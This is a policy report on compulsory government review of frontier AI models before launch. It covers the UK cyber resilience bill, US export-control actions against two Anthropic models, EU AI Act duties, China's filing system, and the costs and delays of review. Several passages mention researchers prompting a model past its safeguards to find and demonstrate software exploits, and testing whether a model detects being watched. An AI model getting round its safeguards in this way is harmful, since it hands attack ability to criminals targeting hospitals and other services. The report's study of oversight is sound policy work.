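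| The developer has to test the model | Ministers or a regulator | Those regulations, and a decision to use the power |
| The developer refuses, or the test goes badly | Ministers or a regulator | A decision to impose a penalty or restrict the model's use |

Only the first step needs no new decision. The regulator could decide that the model is just a convenience, because engineers scheduled repairs without it two years ago. If the agents have replaced those engineers, the argument for designation is much stronger. An essential service might therefore use a model for months before depending on it enough for the regulator to act.

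It also matters who the network company contracts with, because in the bill as introduced, a critical supplier had to supply the essential service directly. If the network company buys its agents from a British software firm that rents the underlying model from OpenAI, the direct supplier is the software firm. The regulator could ask that firm for test results, but the firm probably couldn't provide a version of the model with the safeguards off. To reach OpenAI, the government would have to rely on a broader power, such as the one Smith describes.

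An open-weight model makes this harder still. The network company could download the model and run it on its own computers without a contract with the developer, who might not even know the company exists. Smith thinks a developer could come within scope this way too. Even if she is right, ordering the developer to repair the model would not change the copy already running on the network. Ordering the network company to test or disconnect its copy would be more useful, and regulators have better ways to enforce an order against a British utility.

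The third row is the biggest unknown. Regulations could require a supplier to test its agents for unauthorised actions, give the results to the regulator and repeat the tests after a major update. Or they could require it to report serious incidents within a few days. Narayan's three examples suggest that the promised consultation will cover reporting, learning from incidents and reducing risks that spread between organisations. For a clearing house, it matters far more whether the consultation also covers testing before release.

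If ministers ordered a test, someone would have to design it. An energy regulator understands substations but has no particular expertise in whether a model can detect that it is being watched. The obvious solution would be for AISI's staff to help, which would give them access to a model through another body's legal power. This would also be a new kind of work for them, since they would be testing one customer's equipment instead of a model's general capabilities.

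### Which models the power would miss

In the electricity case, the power applies after the developer has released the model, the network company has built agents on it, and the regulator has decided that the service depends on them. A clearing house would test the model before any of this happened, but its testers would not know about the network company's equipment and might miss a fault that appears only there. It could make sense to have both kinds of test.

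The bill could reach a model earlier in one way. A regulator designates a company, which remains a critical supplier when it launches its next model. Regulations could require a designated developer to test each new version before supplying it to an essential service. If the developer offered the same version to everyone on the same day, testing it for the electricity network might in practice mean testing it before public release. But the developer could avoid the delay by keeping essential services on the old version until the tests were finished.

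It would also miss much of what worries AISI and MI6. When a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, the developer is supplying the criminal and may never have sold anything to the hospital, so the attack does not make it a critical supplier to the hospital. The bill would push the hospital to improve its defences, but it would not obviously let a regulator demand that the developer strengthen its safeguards before launch, unless ministers used the October clause in the broadest way.

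In the earlier example, the flaw on day 18 lets users get round a new model's safeguards and have it write working attacks on hospital software. A clearing house with the power to stop a launch could delay this one. Under the bill, the government might not know the model existed, because no essential service could depend on a model it could not yet buy. Officials might learn about the flaw from the first incident report.

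Biological misuse is even further from the bill's purpose. A model that gave a novice useful help with a biological weapon might endanger far more people than a failed substation would, yet it would not disrupt any network. AISI found safeguard flaws of this kind in GPT-5, and a rule based on critical suppliers would give AISI no right to look for them.

The bill would also mostly not cover models that developers use only internally, because these have no outside customers. Regulators might inspect a designated developer's internal systems to check that its service to the electricity network was secure, and learn something about an unreleased model, but only by chance.

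The bill also leaves out most of the public sector, as critics have pointed out (Martin, 2026, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*). If only a benefits office depended on a model, the supplier rules would therefore probably not cover it.

### Two weeks in October

Smith objects to both the clause's content and how the government introduced it. MPs finished their main stages on the bill on 16 June, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The government tabled the clause four months later, when the bill had reached its last substantive stage for amendments in the Lords. Smith expected the debate on Monday 26 October to be the only real chance to examine it. Two weeks earlier, Narayan had told Parliament that the government was still considering what to do.

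Parliament did get another chance, though a poor one, when the bill returned to the Commons, which has to consider any changes the Lords make. On 24 November MPs voted on a motion to disagree with Lords Amendment 108, as listed in Ayes and Noes' *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The numbering suggests that MPs had more than a hundred amendments to consider, which would leave little time for a clause that none of them had examined in committee.

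Peers had worried about ministerial powers in the bill before the AI clause appeared. An amendment from the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones, listed in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be moved in Grand Committee* (2026), would have removed a minister's power to change the consultation and scrutiny rules for a code of practice. The amendment followed a recommendation from the Lords committee that examines how much power bills delegate to ministers. The AI clause is open to the same criticism because so much of its effect depends on later regulations.

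On 12 October, before the objection was raised, Narayan promised to consider proposals with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators who would have to carry them out, and to keep updating Parliament. That is the closest ministers have come to answering it. The consultation and the secondary legislation would give companies and MPs another chance to examine the plans. But Parliament can normally only accept or reject such regulations, and it rarely rejects them. An MP could not simply add a requirement for testing before release or a limit on inspections.

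Some peers have the opposite complaint about the bill. According to Martin, the Lords National Resilience Committee reported on 16 November that the bill's scope was limited and urged ministers to widen cyber security regulation. The committee also wanted regulators to have enough resources to enforce it. A wider law drafted in a hurry would satisfy the committee but strengthen Smith's objection.

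Martin reports that the government lost two votes in the Lords in October, one on regular reviews of the legislation and the other on a register of foreign powers that threaten Britain's cyber security. Neither vote was on the AI clause, so it probably went into the bill. The two Houses were still settling the text at the time of the November vote, and it is unclear whether the bill had become law by early December. Even if it had, testing AI suppliers would still depend on regulations that ministers had promised to consult on.

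### Why ministers want this power but oppose a general duty

In December, Reynolds objected to a British law that might make the country lose access to frontier models. A power over critical suppliers carries less of that risk. A developer could launch its model in Britain on the same day as in the United States, and the government could decide later whether a particular use was important enough to justify a demand. Most developers might never receive one. A general duty to test would affect every launch the law covered, including those ministers did not want to delay.

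The power also fits the argument ministers made for the original bill. They can tell a company that Britain wants assurances about a model because the electricity supply depends on it. That demand is easier to defend to Washington than a claim to inspect every American model first, and it resembles what a large customer might require in a contract.

A reserve power is also useful in diplomacy. Business Quarter reports that the government hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Burnham wants common technical standards, transparency and independent verification, but has not ruled out introducing protections before those talks finish. The October clause could let him do so without another bill.

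So the two positions are compatible if ministers use the clause to investigate incidents and protect a small number of essential services. They are much harder to reconcile if, as Smith reads it, the clause lets the government order any foreign developer to test its models. A developer might then refuse to supply British customers, which is the outcome Reynolds fears from a general duty. Ministers' discretion makes that less likely at any given time, but it also means that a company deciding whether to sell to a British energy supplier cannot know what they will ask of it later.

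## What government review has done in the United States, the European Union and China

Some companies elsewhere already have to guess what a government might demand, as a company selling to British energy suppliers would. In June 2026 the US government promised not to require licences for AI models, and ten days later it forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models. The European Union has published its rules and lets developers release models without waiting for permission. China requires permission first, but it tests mainly for what a model says and much less for what it could help someone do.

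### A voluntary order with a 30-day window

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles American signals intelligence, uses secret tests of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together.

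The 30 days end when those partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. If the partners had it to themselves for two weeks, the public could get it 44 days after the government did. The secret tests also measure only cyber capabilities, so the order would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking.

The order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licensing or preclearance. Just Security, an online law journal, argues that Trump could not lawfully have created a compulsory scheme this way, because the order relies on no existing statute that would allow one. Less than two weeks earlier, Trump had refused to sign a very similar draft out of concern for innovation. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reports that the draft gave the government 90 days. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive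 Order* (2026) reports that some in the industry wanted 14. Anyone setting a statutory time limit in Britain could expect a similar range of demands.

In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warn clients of the law firm Skadden that companies that stay out of the voluntary scheme may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts. Davis Wright Tremaine, another law firm, says the classified threshold gives officials some freedom to widen or narrow the scheme without telling the public. On paper, the scheme was still lighter than Britain's, and Skadden's lawyers thought AISI had the more institutionalised role.

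### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of vetted partners. The US government, AISI and several private organisations had already spent thousands of hours in total helping Anthropic attack Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), none had found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities.

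Three days after the launch, Anthropic received an export control directive requiring it to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. It had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. British users lost access to a model whose safeguards AISI had helped to test, and the order's terms also covered AISI's British staff.

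The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tried could produce the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. But it also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, tested the safeguards in place before and after the episode and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

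If that is right, the government's own testers were less worried than the officials who gave the order. Sexton (2026) writes in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, that the officials who heard about the flaw had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations. Any British scheme that splits testing from enforcement risks the same problem. The regulator's staff might hear about a flaw from a minister or a rival company, and they would need to ask AISI how serious it was before acting.

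Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export Mythos 5 or Fable 5 (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Customers got Fable 5 back the next day.

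The order probably improved safety only slightly, since it closed one narrow route to abilities that other models already offered. It had a larger effect on Anthropic, which promised the US government expanded early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, technical staff to work beside the government's testers, and computing power for the testers' research. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a fragile truce. Compulsion got testers better access, but Anthropic could hardly move out of the government's reach.

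Anthropic said it supported giving the government power to block releases under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", but complained that this order was none of those things.

### The restricted start of GPT-5.6

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, after previewing it with the government for about a month. It had planned to offer the model openly, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the company had expected it might need to stagger the release, but had not expected that officials would have to approve each customer or that it would start with only about 20.

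The government allowed a broad launch on 8 July, at least 12 days later than OpenAI had intended. OpenAI said it did not think this kind of process should become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users, developers and businesses. According to Fortune (2026), the company nevertheless described its own case as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. OpenAI was probably free to refuse, but it had just seen the government take a rival's best product off the market.

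### Licensing without published rules

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, Adam Conner argues that these steps together amount to licensing because officials decide what standards a model must meet, who may have it early and when the public can use it. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached the same conclusion on the day OpenAI announced GPT-5.6.

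There is a reasonable case against calling this licensing, because a licence normally applies to everyone who wants to sell the product. The government had used legal force against one company, for 18 days, and had made a non-binding request to another. But a developer that expects punishment for launching without approval will seek approval, whatever the order calls the arrangement, so "licensing" describes how companies now have to plan a launch better than it describes American law.

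Companies also have to plan without a published standard. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not release it. That month, five Democratic senators asked about the standards for judging a model's risk to national security, which the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) called opaque. In September, the campaign group Protect Democracy went to court for information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing them with foreign governments. The limits on sharing matter to AISI because the White House asked in September for new models to be held back from it.

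Secrecy makes it hard to tell a safety decision from a political one. The Pentagon had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the June order may have been part of the same feud. Conner concedes that the action may have been legitimate and another administration might have done something similar. Sexton asks whether officials would have issued the same order if someone had phoned them about a jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Nobody outside the government can answer that, because there is no published standard.

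Other critics think the government is doing too much. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk intelligence firm RANE, predicts that the restrictions will slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. That may happen if the delays get longer, but the two in June and July each lasted less than three weeks. A better-supported complaint is that officials were unprepared. PYMNTS reports that a former Biden administration adviser told Politico the government had hired none of the experts it needed and was running an "almost vibes-based system".

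The British bill on critical suppliers could cause a mild version of the same problem. Publishing the criteria before using the power would avoid much of it, and a country of any size can do that.

### The bills before Congress

By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

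Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to a compulsory clearing house with full powers. Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would do the testing. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. Models would have to meet official safety standards, and developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The government could also limit how quickly a company's capabilities grow. The commerce secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but most of the bill would take 18 months to come into force. If a developer replaced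 its models as quickly as OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra, it could go through seven generations before the tests began.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. In the July version, which Trahan wrote with the Republican Jay Obernolte, government-licensed private verifiers would check developers' safety measures. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could suspend or restrict the model, even during development. Sexton, who favours compulsory vetting, points out a weakness in this design. Nobody would have to decide before launch whether to block a model, so it would be released unless someone reported a danger.

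The July bill offered a definition of acceptable risk, which British proposals mostly lack. Risk mitigation would be adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Ministers might hesitate to copy this test because a very useful model could pass with a much larger chance of catastrophe than a less useful one, and developers would have a strong incentive to estimate the benefits generously.

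Stan (2026) reported in September, in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, that Senate negotiators were working on their own draft, which would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. None of the three bills under consideration in December would override stronger state laws. California's SB 53 was already in force by then.

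### A deadline without a veto

OpenAI published a proposal for a federal law on 2 June. The law would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release, once CAISI was ready. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a launch, and if it missed a statutory deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Review would therefore be compulsory but carry no veto, as in the earlier example of the flaw found on day 18.

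Khan (2026) argues in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, that such a review is binding only to the extent that the reviewer can carry it out. If CAISI has too few staff for its workload, it misses the deadline and the model is released unexamined. Even when CAISI finishes on time, the developer can overrule it, but would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response, and could later be liable for severe harm. Khan thinks this combination is workable for most risks but not for catastrophes, because liability cannot reverse the harm from a biological attack.

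Anthropic and OpenAI released five models between 1 and 22 September 2026. A reviewer with a 30-day deadline and enough staff for two reviews at a time would have had to let three of them through untested. Sexton considers CAISI's budget of $15 million a year too small for systematic assessment and wants Congress to raise it to at least $100 million.

Khan suggests that a missed deadline by the reviewer could trigger a short, limited extension instead of automatic permission. That would give testers a chance to finish, but the developer would have to wait because the government had not hired enough of them. British legislators would have to choose between these defaults, and the choice may matter as much as the length of the deadline. Khan does see a legitimate reason for OpenAI's design, since it avoids putting a single government censor between a company and its customers.

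Anthropic disagrees with OpenAI on this point. Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic proposed a framework, modelled on American aviation safety, that would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. Two days later, the US government used a power to stop releases against Anthropic.

### The European Union's duties without a permit

The EU's AI Act began as a law about particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. The EU "scrambled" to modify it after generative models arrived, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The final act, passed in 2024, has separate duties for general-purpose models, with stricter ones for models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the same threshold that ControlAI proposes for Britain. The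 European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model does not.

A developer's first duty is to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. A company that plans a training run large enough to cross the threshold may therefore have to report the model while it is still training, months before release.

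Before putting the model on the European market, the developer must write technical documentation, evaluate the model (including by having people try to make it misbehave), and assess and reduce its systemic risks. It must also protect the model against theft, publish a summary of the training data, and give other companies the information they need to build products on the model. After launch, it must report serious incidents and keep its risk assessment up to date. Developers that publish their model's weights are exempt from some of the ordinary paperwork, unless the model poses systemic risk.

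Most large developers meet these duties by following a code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. A signatory writes a safety framework and, for each model, a report explaining why the remaining risks are acceptable. It sends the report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the time the model reaches the market. A developer acting in good faith can send the full report up to 15 working days later if it sends a shorter one first.

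The AI Office does not have to approve the report or reply to it, so a developer could file it and launch the model the same day. A company that found a flaw on day 18 would be legally required to deal with it, but no official would check before launch that it had done so.

The AI Office's powers are much stronger once a model is on the market. Under the act's timetable, these powers took full effect on 2 August 2026. The office can demand documents and, if those are not enough, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it. It can require access through the developer's interface or other technical means, including access to source code. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that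 were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The EU requires companies to notify it about their models, can compel access to them, and can stop them in an emergency, but it has no waiting period. This arrangement suits a model on the company's own servers better than an open-weight one, because a recall order cannot delete copies that people have already downloaded.

The AI Act's effects are hard to measure so early. Companies had already promised at Seoul to publish safety frameworks, so the Act is not solely responsible for them. But it does turn part of that promise into a legal duty backed by fines. Google faced no such duty in Britain when it reported late on Gemini 2.5 Pro. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, from the free-market think tank AEI, blames European technology regulation for delayed product launches and reduced investment. Even if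 that is right, the AI Act's rules on models don't require approval, so they cannot have delayed a launch by making a company wait for it.

### China's filing system

China has required a check before launch since 15 August 2023, when its interim measures on generative AI took effect. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice covers most general chatbots. Providers must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. This "filing", as it is officially called, works as an approval because a company cannot lawfully open the service to the public until the process is complete.

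The company first tests the model itself or hires someone else to do it. A technical standard of February 2024 lists 31 risks and sets numerical pass marks. Staff must inspect at least 4,000 samples of the training data by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable. The company must also write at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the model's answers to a random sample of them must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should not answer, and may refuse no more than 5% of a set that it should answer. The regulator's provincial office reviews the file and can try out the service before passing the case to the CAC in Beijing.

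Much of China's review concerns political speech. The first group of risks in the standard covers content that violates "core socialist values", and the others include discrimination, commercial misconduct and infringement of people's rights. The James Madison Institute, an American free-market think tank, describes the system as a veto over which AI products citizens can use and what those products may say. It warns that any government able to block a company's revenue can extract concessions, beginning with sensible safety measures and ending with control of speech. British law could reduce that danger by limiting review to named risks, such as help with weapons, and allowing appeals against conditions unrelated to those risks.

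The measures set no overall deadline, and applications have often taken months. Baidu opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to invited users in March 2023 but could not offer it to everyone until 31 August, about two weeks after the measures took effect. By the end of 2024, the CAC had counted 302 completed filings, 238 of them in that year, or between four and five a week. Few of these were frontier models. Another 105 products went through a simpler local registration in 2024 because they used a model that had already completed the process.

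China's experience weakens the claim that a check before launch must halt development. Its developers have kept releasing models, and the best open ones were only months behind closed American models on AISI's cyber tests. But this is poor evidence that a compulsory safety review would be quick. A 90% pass mark is possible because testers can mark an answer in minutes and tolerate one failure in ten. That standard would not work for an agent that must not break into a hospital's systems more than once in 10,000 tasks. China's filing duty also applies to public services, so a company that only publishes a model's weights may not need to file.

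### How the three compare

| | United States, in practice | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A classified test of cyber capability; officials have also intervened case by case | More than 10²⁵ training operations, or designation by the Commission | A public generative AI service that could influence opinion |
| Who tests | Government agencies, along with the developer and its chosen testers | The developer, with outside help; the AI Office can test later | The developer or a firm it hires, then the regulator |
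| Deadline | Up to 30 days of voluntary access; none for export controls | Two weeks to notify; no waiting period before launch | No overall deadline; often months |
| Power to stop | Export controls, with no published standard for AI | Restriction, withdrawal or recall after launch | The service cannot open until the filing is complete |
| Observed effect | Two models withdrawn for over two weeks; GPT-5.6 restricted for at least 12 days | Safety reports to a regulator; critics blame EU technology rules for late launches | 302 filings by the end of 2024; strong controls on content |

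A government can stop a model without a formal approval system. Of the three governments, only the one that disclaimed licensing abruptly withdrew a frontier model from users around the world. British ministers might therefore act with more restraint under a law that spells out when they may intervene than with no law until an emergency. This argument supports a clearing house with limited powers as well as one with a veto.

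Britain could copy the EU's reporting requirements more easily than anything else in the table. Developers already write these reports for Brussels, so sending a copy to London would take little extra work, and AISI could use them to decide which models to test first. Getting developers to comply with a rule that only Britain imposed would be harder. The EU has about 450 million people and Britain about 70 million, so a developer that would accept a difficult rule to keep its European customers might not do so to keep its British ones.

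China's checks depend on conditions that Britain does not have and would not want. Most of the companies that file are Chinese, and their home market is too large to give up. The state can also block foreign services that do not take part. If a British regulator refused a model, the foreign company that made it could still launch it everywhere else.

The American order took effect quickly because Anthropic is an American company. The company obeyed within hours, even though that meant shutting out its customers worldwide. If the British government had issued the order, Anthropic could have complied by cutting off only its users in Britain. British hospitals and banks would then have lost a tool for finding their own security flaws, while an attacker in another country could have kept using it.

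## What a compulsory review would cost and how much delay it would add

A government review can burden four groups. Taxpayers fund the reviewer, developers pay to comply, hospitals and banks can lose a tool for finding their own security flaws, and ordinary customers may get new models later. It helps to assess these burdens separately, because reducing one can increase another. For example, hiring too few reviewers saves taxpayers money but makes everyone else wait longer.

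### What AISI can afford

AISI had £66 million for the financial year 2025/26. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, its parent department at the time, planned to give it £60 million a year after that until 2029/30, to maintain its current operations (DSIT, 2025).

HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for AISI on 24 October. Four days later, the chancellor, John Healey, presented a Budget with more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology firms, according to Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026). Spread evenly over the three financial years to 2029/30, the extra £120 million would bring AISI's budget to £100 million a year. The Treasury intends the money for testing, research and technical standards, but a compulsory scheme would also need case officers and lawyers.

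CAISI, the American testing centre, has $15 million a year, less than a quarter of AISI's budget. Sexton notes that the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, also wants at least $100 million for CAISI. AISI's budget could soon pass $100 million, though it also covers work that has little to do with reviewing releases, such as studies of how AI persuades people.

AISI has more than 100 technical staff, and DSIT (2026) reported in July that it had secured access agreements with the major frontier developers. AISI also has priority access to a national public computing programme worth over £1.5 billion, but it shares the programme with other researchers and cannot spend the money on anything else. The computers are most useful for open-weight models, which AISI can run itself.

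Running the tests can be cheap. A dozen GPT-6.2 Astra runs on AISI's hardest cyber range would cost about $2,000, at the median of $168 per run. Finding people to build such a range and interpret the results is much harder, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that AISI pays them less than private companies would. AISI has still recruited well, but extra funding will not let it hire many more experts unless the government allows it to raise salaries.

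### What developers would pay

A developer that works with AISI and sells in the European Union already does much of the work a compulsory British review would require. It evaluates its models, writes safety reports and keeps some engineers free to answer testers' questions. The review would add legal checks, since a company will be more careful with a document it sends to a regulator than with one it sends to a research partner. A company that has never let outsiders test a model with the safeguards removed would have much more extra work.

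Delay could easily cost more than any of this. If a new model would bring its developer an extra £100 million a year from British customers, each day of delay would cost about £270,000 in sales, and ten days would cost £2.7 million. The developer would recover some of that from customers who buy later anyway, but it might still pay for extra testers if they could get the model out a week sooner.

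### How many days a review adds

A 30-day review does not necessarily delay a launch by 30 days. The added delay is the length of the review minus the time left before the planned launch, or zero if that comes out negative:

added delay = max(0, review time − time left before launch)

A 30-day review delays a launch by 10 days if it begins 20 days before the planned date, and causes no delay if it begins at least 30 days before.

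AISI began testing GPT-6.2 Astra on 10 November 2026, a week before OpenAI published its safety report on the model. If OpenAI had planned to launch on the day of the report, a 30-day review starting on 10 November would have delayed the launch by 23 days, to 10 December. That is a long delay, given that the previous model was OpenAI's best for only about two and a half months. OpenAI would presumably have submitted Astra earlier if the law had required a month's review.

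Submitting a model earlier would give testers a less finished version to work on, a drawback the formula leaves out. The review time should include repairs and any wait for a free team of testers. It should also include another government's review if the two run one after the other. Two 30-day reviews, one British and one American, would take 60 days in sequence but 30 if they ran at the same time.

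These delays do not accumulate from one model to the next. If every launch slips by ten days, the first model and the fifth each reach British customers ten days later than they otherwise would. The delay would grow only if developers postponed work on each model until the previous one was out, which seems unlikely when they are competing with each other.

### Models that reached Britain late

Some models already reach the UK later than the United States, or not at all. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), covers 375 language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers compared each model's release in the UK and the EU with its US release. When a model was late or missing, they used public sources to judge the most likely reason.

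Companies delayed or withheld 7% of the releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, or about 26 and 41 releases respectively. These counts fit the study's total of 68 cases if a model that was late in both markets counts twice.

The study tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation. Another nine had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing languages or a product that wasn't ready. These figures combine the two markets, but even if all 12 cases not attributed mainly to regulation were British, regulation would still be the main cause of about half of Britain's delays.

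Britain had no law on frontier AI during those eight years, so such a law cannot have caused the delays. The main barrier was data protection law, especially its limits on training models with personal data. Models that handled images, sound or live video were affected more than text-only models. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) attributes the European delays to the General Data Protection Regulation, and British law is broadly similar. Technology companies often blame other EU laws as well, including the AI Act and the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms (Euronews, 2026). GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any releases, but the act's duties for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the period, and the Commission could not yet enforce them.

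Smith cites the 7% figure as evidence that regulatory friction is already delaying British access. Such friction did delay access in the past, but the study found no case in the first five months of 2026 in which a company released a model to the public in the United States but held it back from Britain or the EU. Britain also never waited for the model that then ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of overall ability. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus while that model ranked first, although European developers could build on it immediately. Meta was responsible for much of the problem, having delayed or withheld about 15% of its releases in Britain and 26% in the EU.

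The study cannot predict what a compulsory review would do, because neither Britain nor the EU required official approval before launch during the study period. The 7% figure also does not distinguish between a model that arrived a week late and one that never arrived. And because the study measures delay in Britain relative to the United States, it would show none if a developer held a model back worldwide to wait for a British review.

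Its comparison of Britain with the EU is more useful for drafting a law. The two had broadly similar data protection rules, but the EU's caused more delays. GovAI thinks this is probably because European regulators enforced the rules more aggressively and took longer to explain how they applied to language models. If so, a British reviewer could avoid some delays by publishing clear guidance before the duty took effect.

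### What defenders lose by waiting

Delaying a model's release only inconveniences most customers, but it can be dangerous for the people who defend computer networks. In April 2026, the ministers Kendall and Jarvis warned business leaders in *AI cyber threats* (2026) that new models could find weaknesses that once took rare expertise to find. Ritchie writes that Anthropic's Mythos had uncovered thousands of unknown vulnerabilities, and that the chancellor told banks to prepare for a major security event. A bank with such a model can repair flaws before a criminal with a similar one finds them.

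Smith centres her case for fast access on this. Her example is a flaw that someone found in October with OpenAI's tools. It was in PHP, a programming language that experts estimate 70% of websites use. But PHP is shared software, so once anyone publishes a repair, British websites can install it whether or not Britain has the model. A British delay matters more for software that only British organisations can inspect, such as a hospital's own booking system or the government code in which Narayan's pilots found more than 1,300 vulnerabilities.

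How much a delay matters also depends on how soon attackers catch up. The AI Security Institute measured a lag of four to seven months before open-weight models caught up. If attackers had to wait that long, a ten-day delay would use up 5% to 8% of the defenders' head start, and a 30-day delay would use up 14% to 25%.

Those percentages may be too low, because some attackers will get past a closed model's safeguards instead of waiting for an open model. If Britain alone delayed a model, a criminal abroad could start working on it on the day of the American launch while a British bank was still waiting. If the developer delayed it everywhere, most attackers would have to wait as well. A review that applies only in Britain therefore does the most harm to British defenders, unless it leads the developer to make a fix that protects people everywhere.

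Letting defenders use the model during the review would avoid much of this harm. Sexton wants tiered releases that give trusted defenders of critical infrastructure access first. The government's new £70 million National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre is an obvious candidate for early access. It will use AI tools to find weaknesses in infrastructure and the wider economy, and without early access it would have to work without the best model for a month.

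Early access also has problems, because each extra user might leak a login or misuse the model, and somebody must decide which banks get it. But the number of users could stay small, and the reviewer would learn how the model behaves on real networks.

### Twenty reviews a year

How long companies wait will depend largely on how many teams the reviewer has. If developers submit 20 models a year and each takes one team four weeks to review, that is 80 team-weeks of work. One team working all 52 weeks of the year could review only 13 of the models. Two teams would have 104 weeks between them and would be busy about 77% of the time.

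Even so, a queue would form if several models arrived close together. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI launched one model on the 1st, one on the 3rd and three on the 22nd. If five submissions arrived at the same intervals, two teams would start on the first two immediately and finish about four weeks later. They would then start on two of the other three. The last model would wait five weeks for a team and get its result nine weeks after submission.

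| | One team | Two teams | Three teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload as a share of the time available in a year | 154% | 77% | 51% |
| Time from submission to result for the last model in a September-style surge | 17 weeks | 9 weeks | just over 5 weeks |

A third team would shorten the longest wait by almost four weeks, but all three teams would then have no review to do for almost half the year. AISI could use that time to build new tests, which it has to do anyway, but the Treasury might cut a team that was busy only half the time.

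Three teams of ten would take almost a third of AISI's current technical staff. A proportional share of AISI's £66 million budget would be about £20 million a year, or £1 million for each of the 20 reviews. That probably overstates the cost of testing alone, since AISI's budget includes research and grants, but a regulator would also have legal costs that AISI does not.

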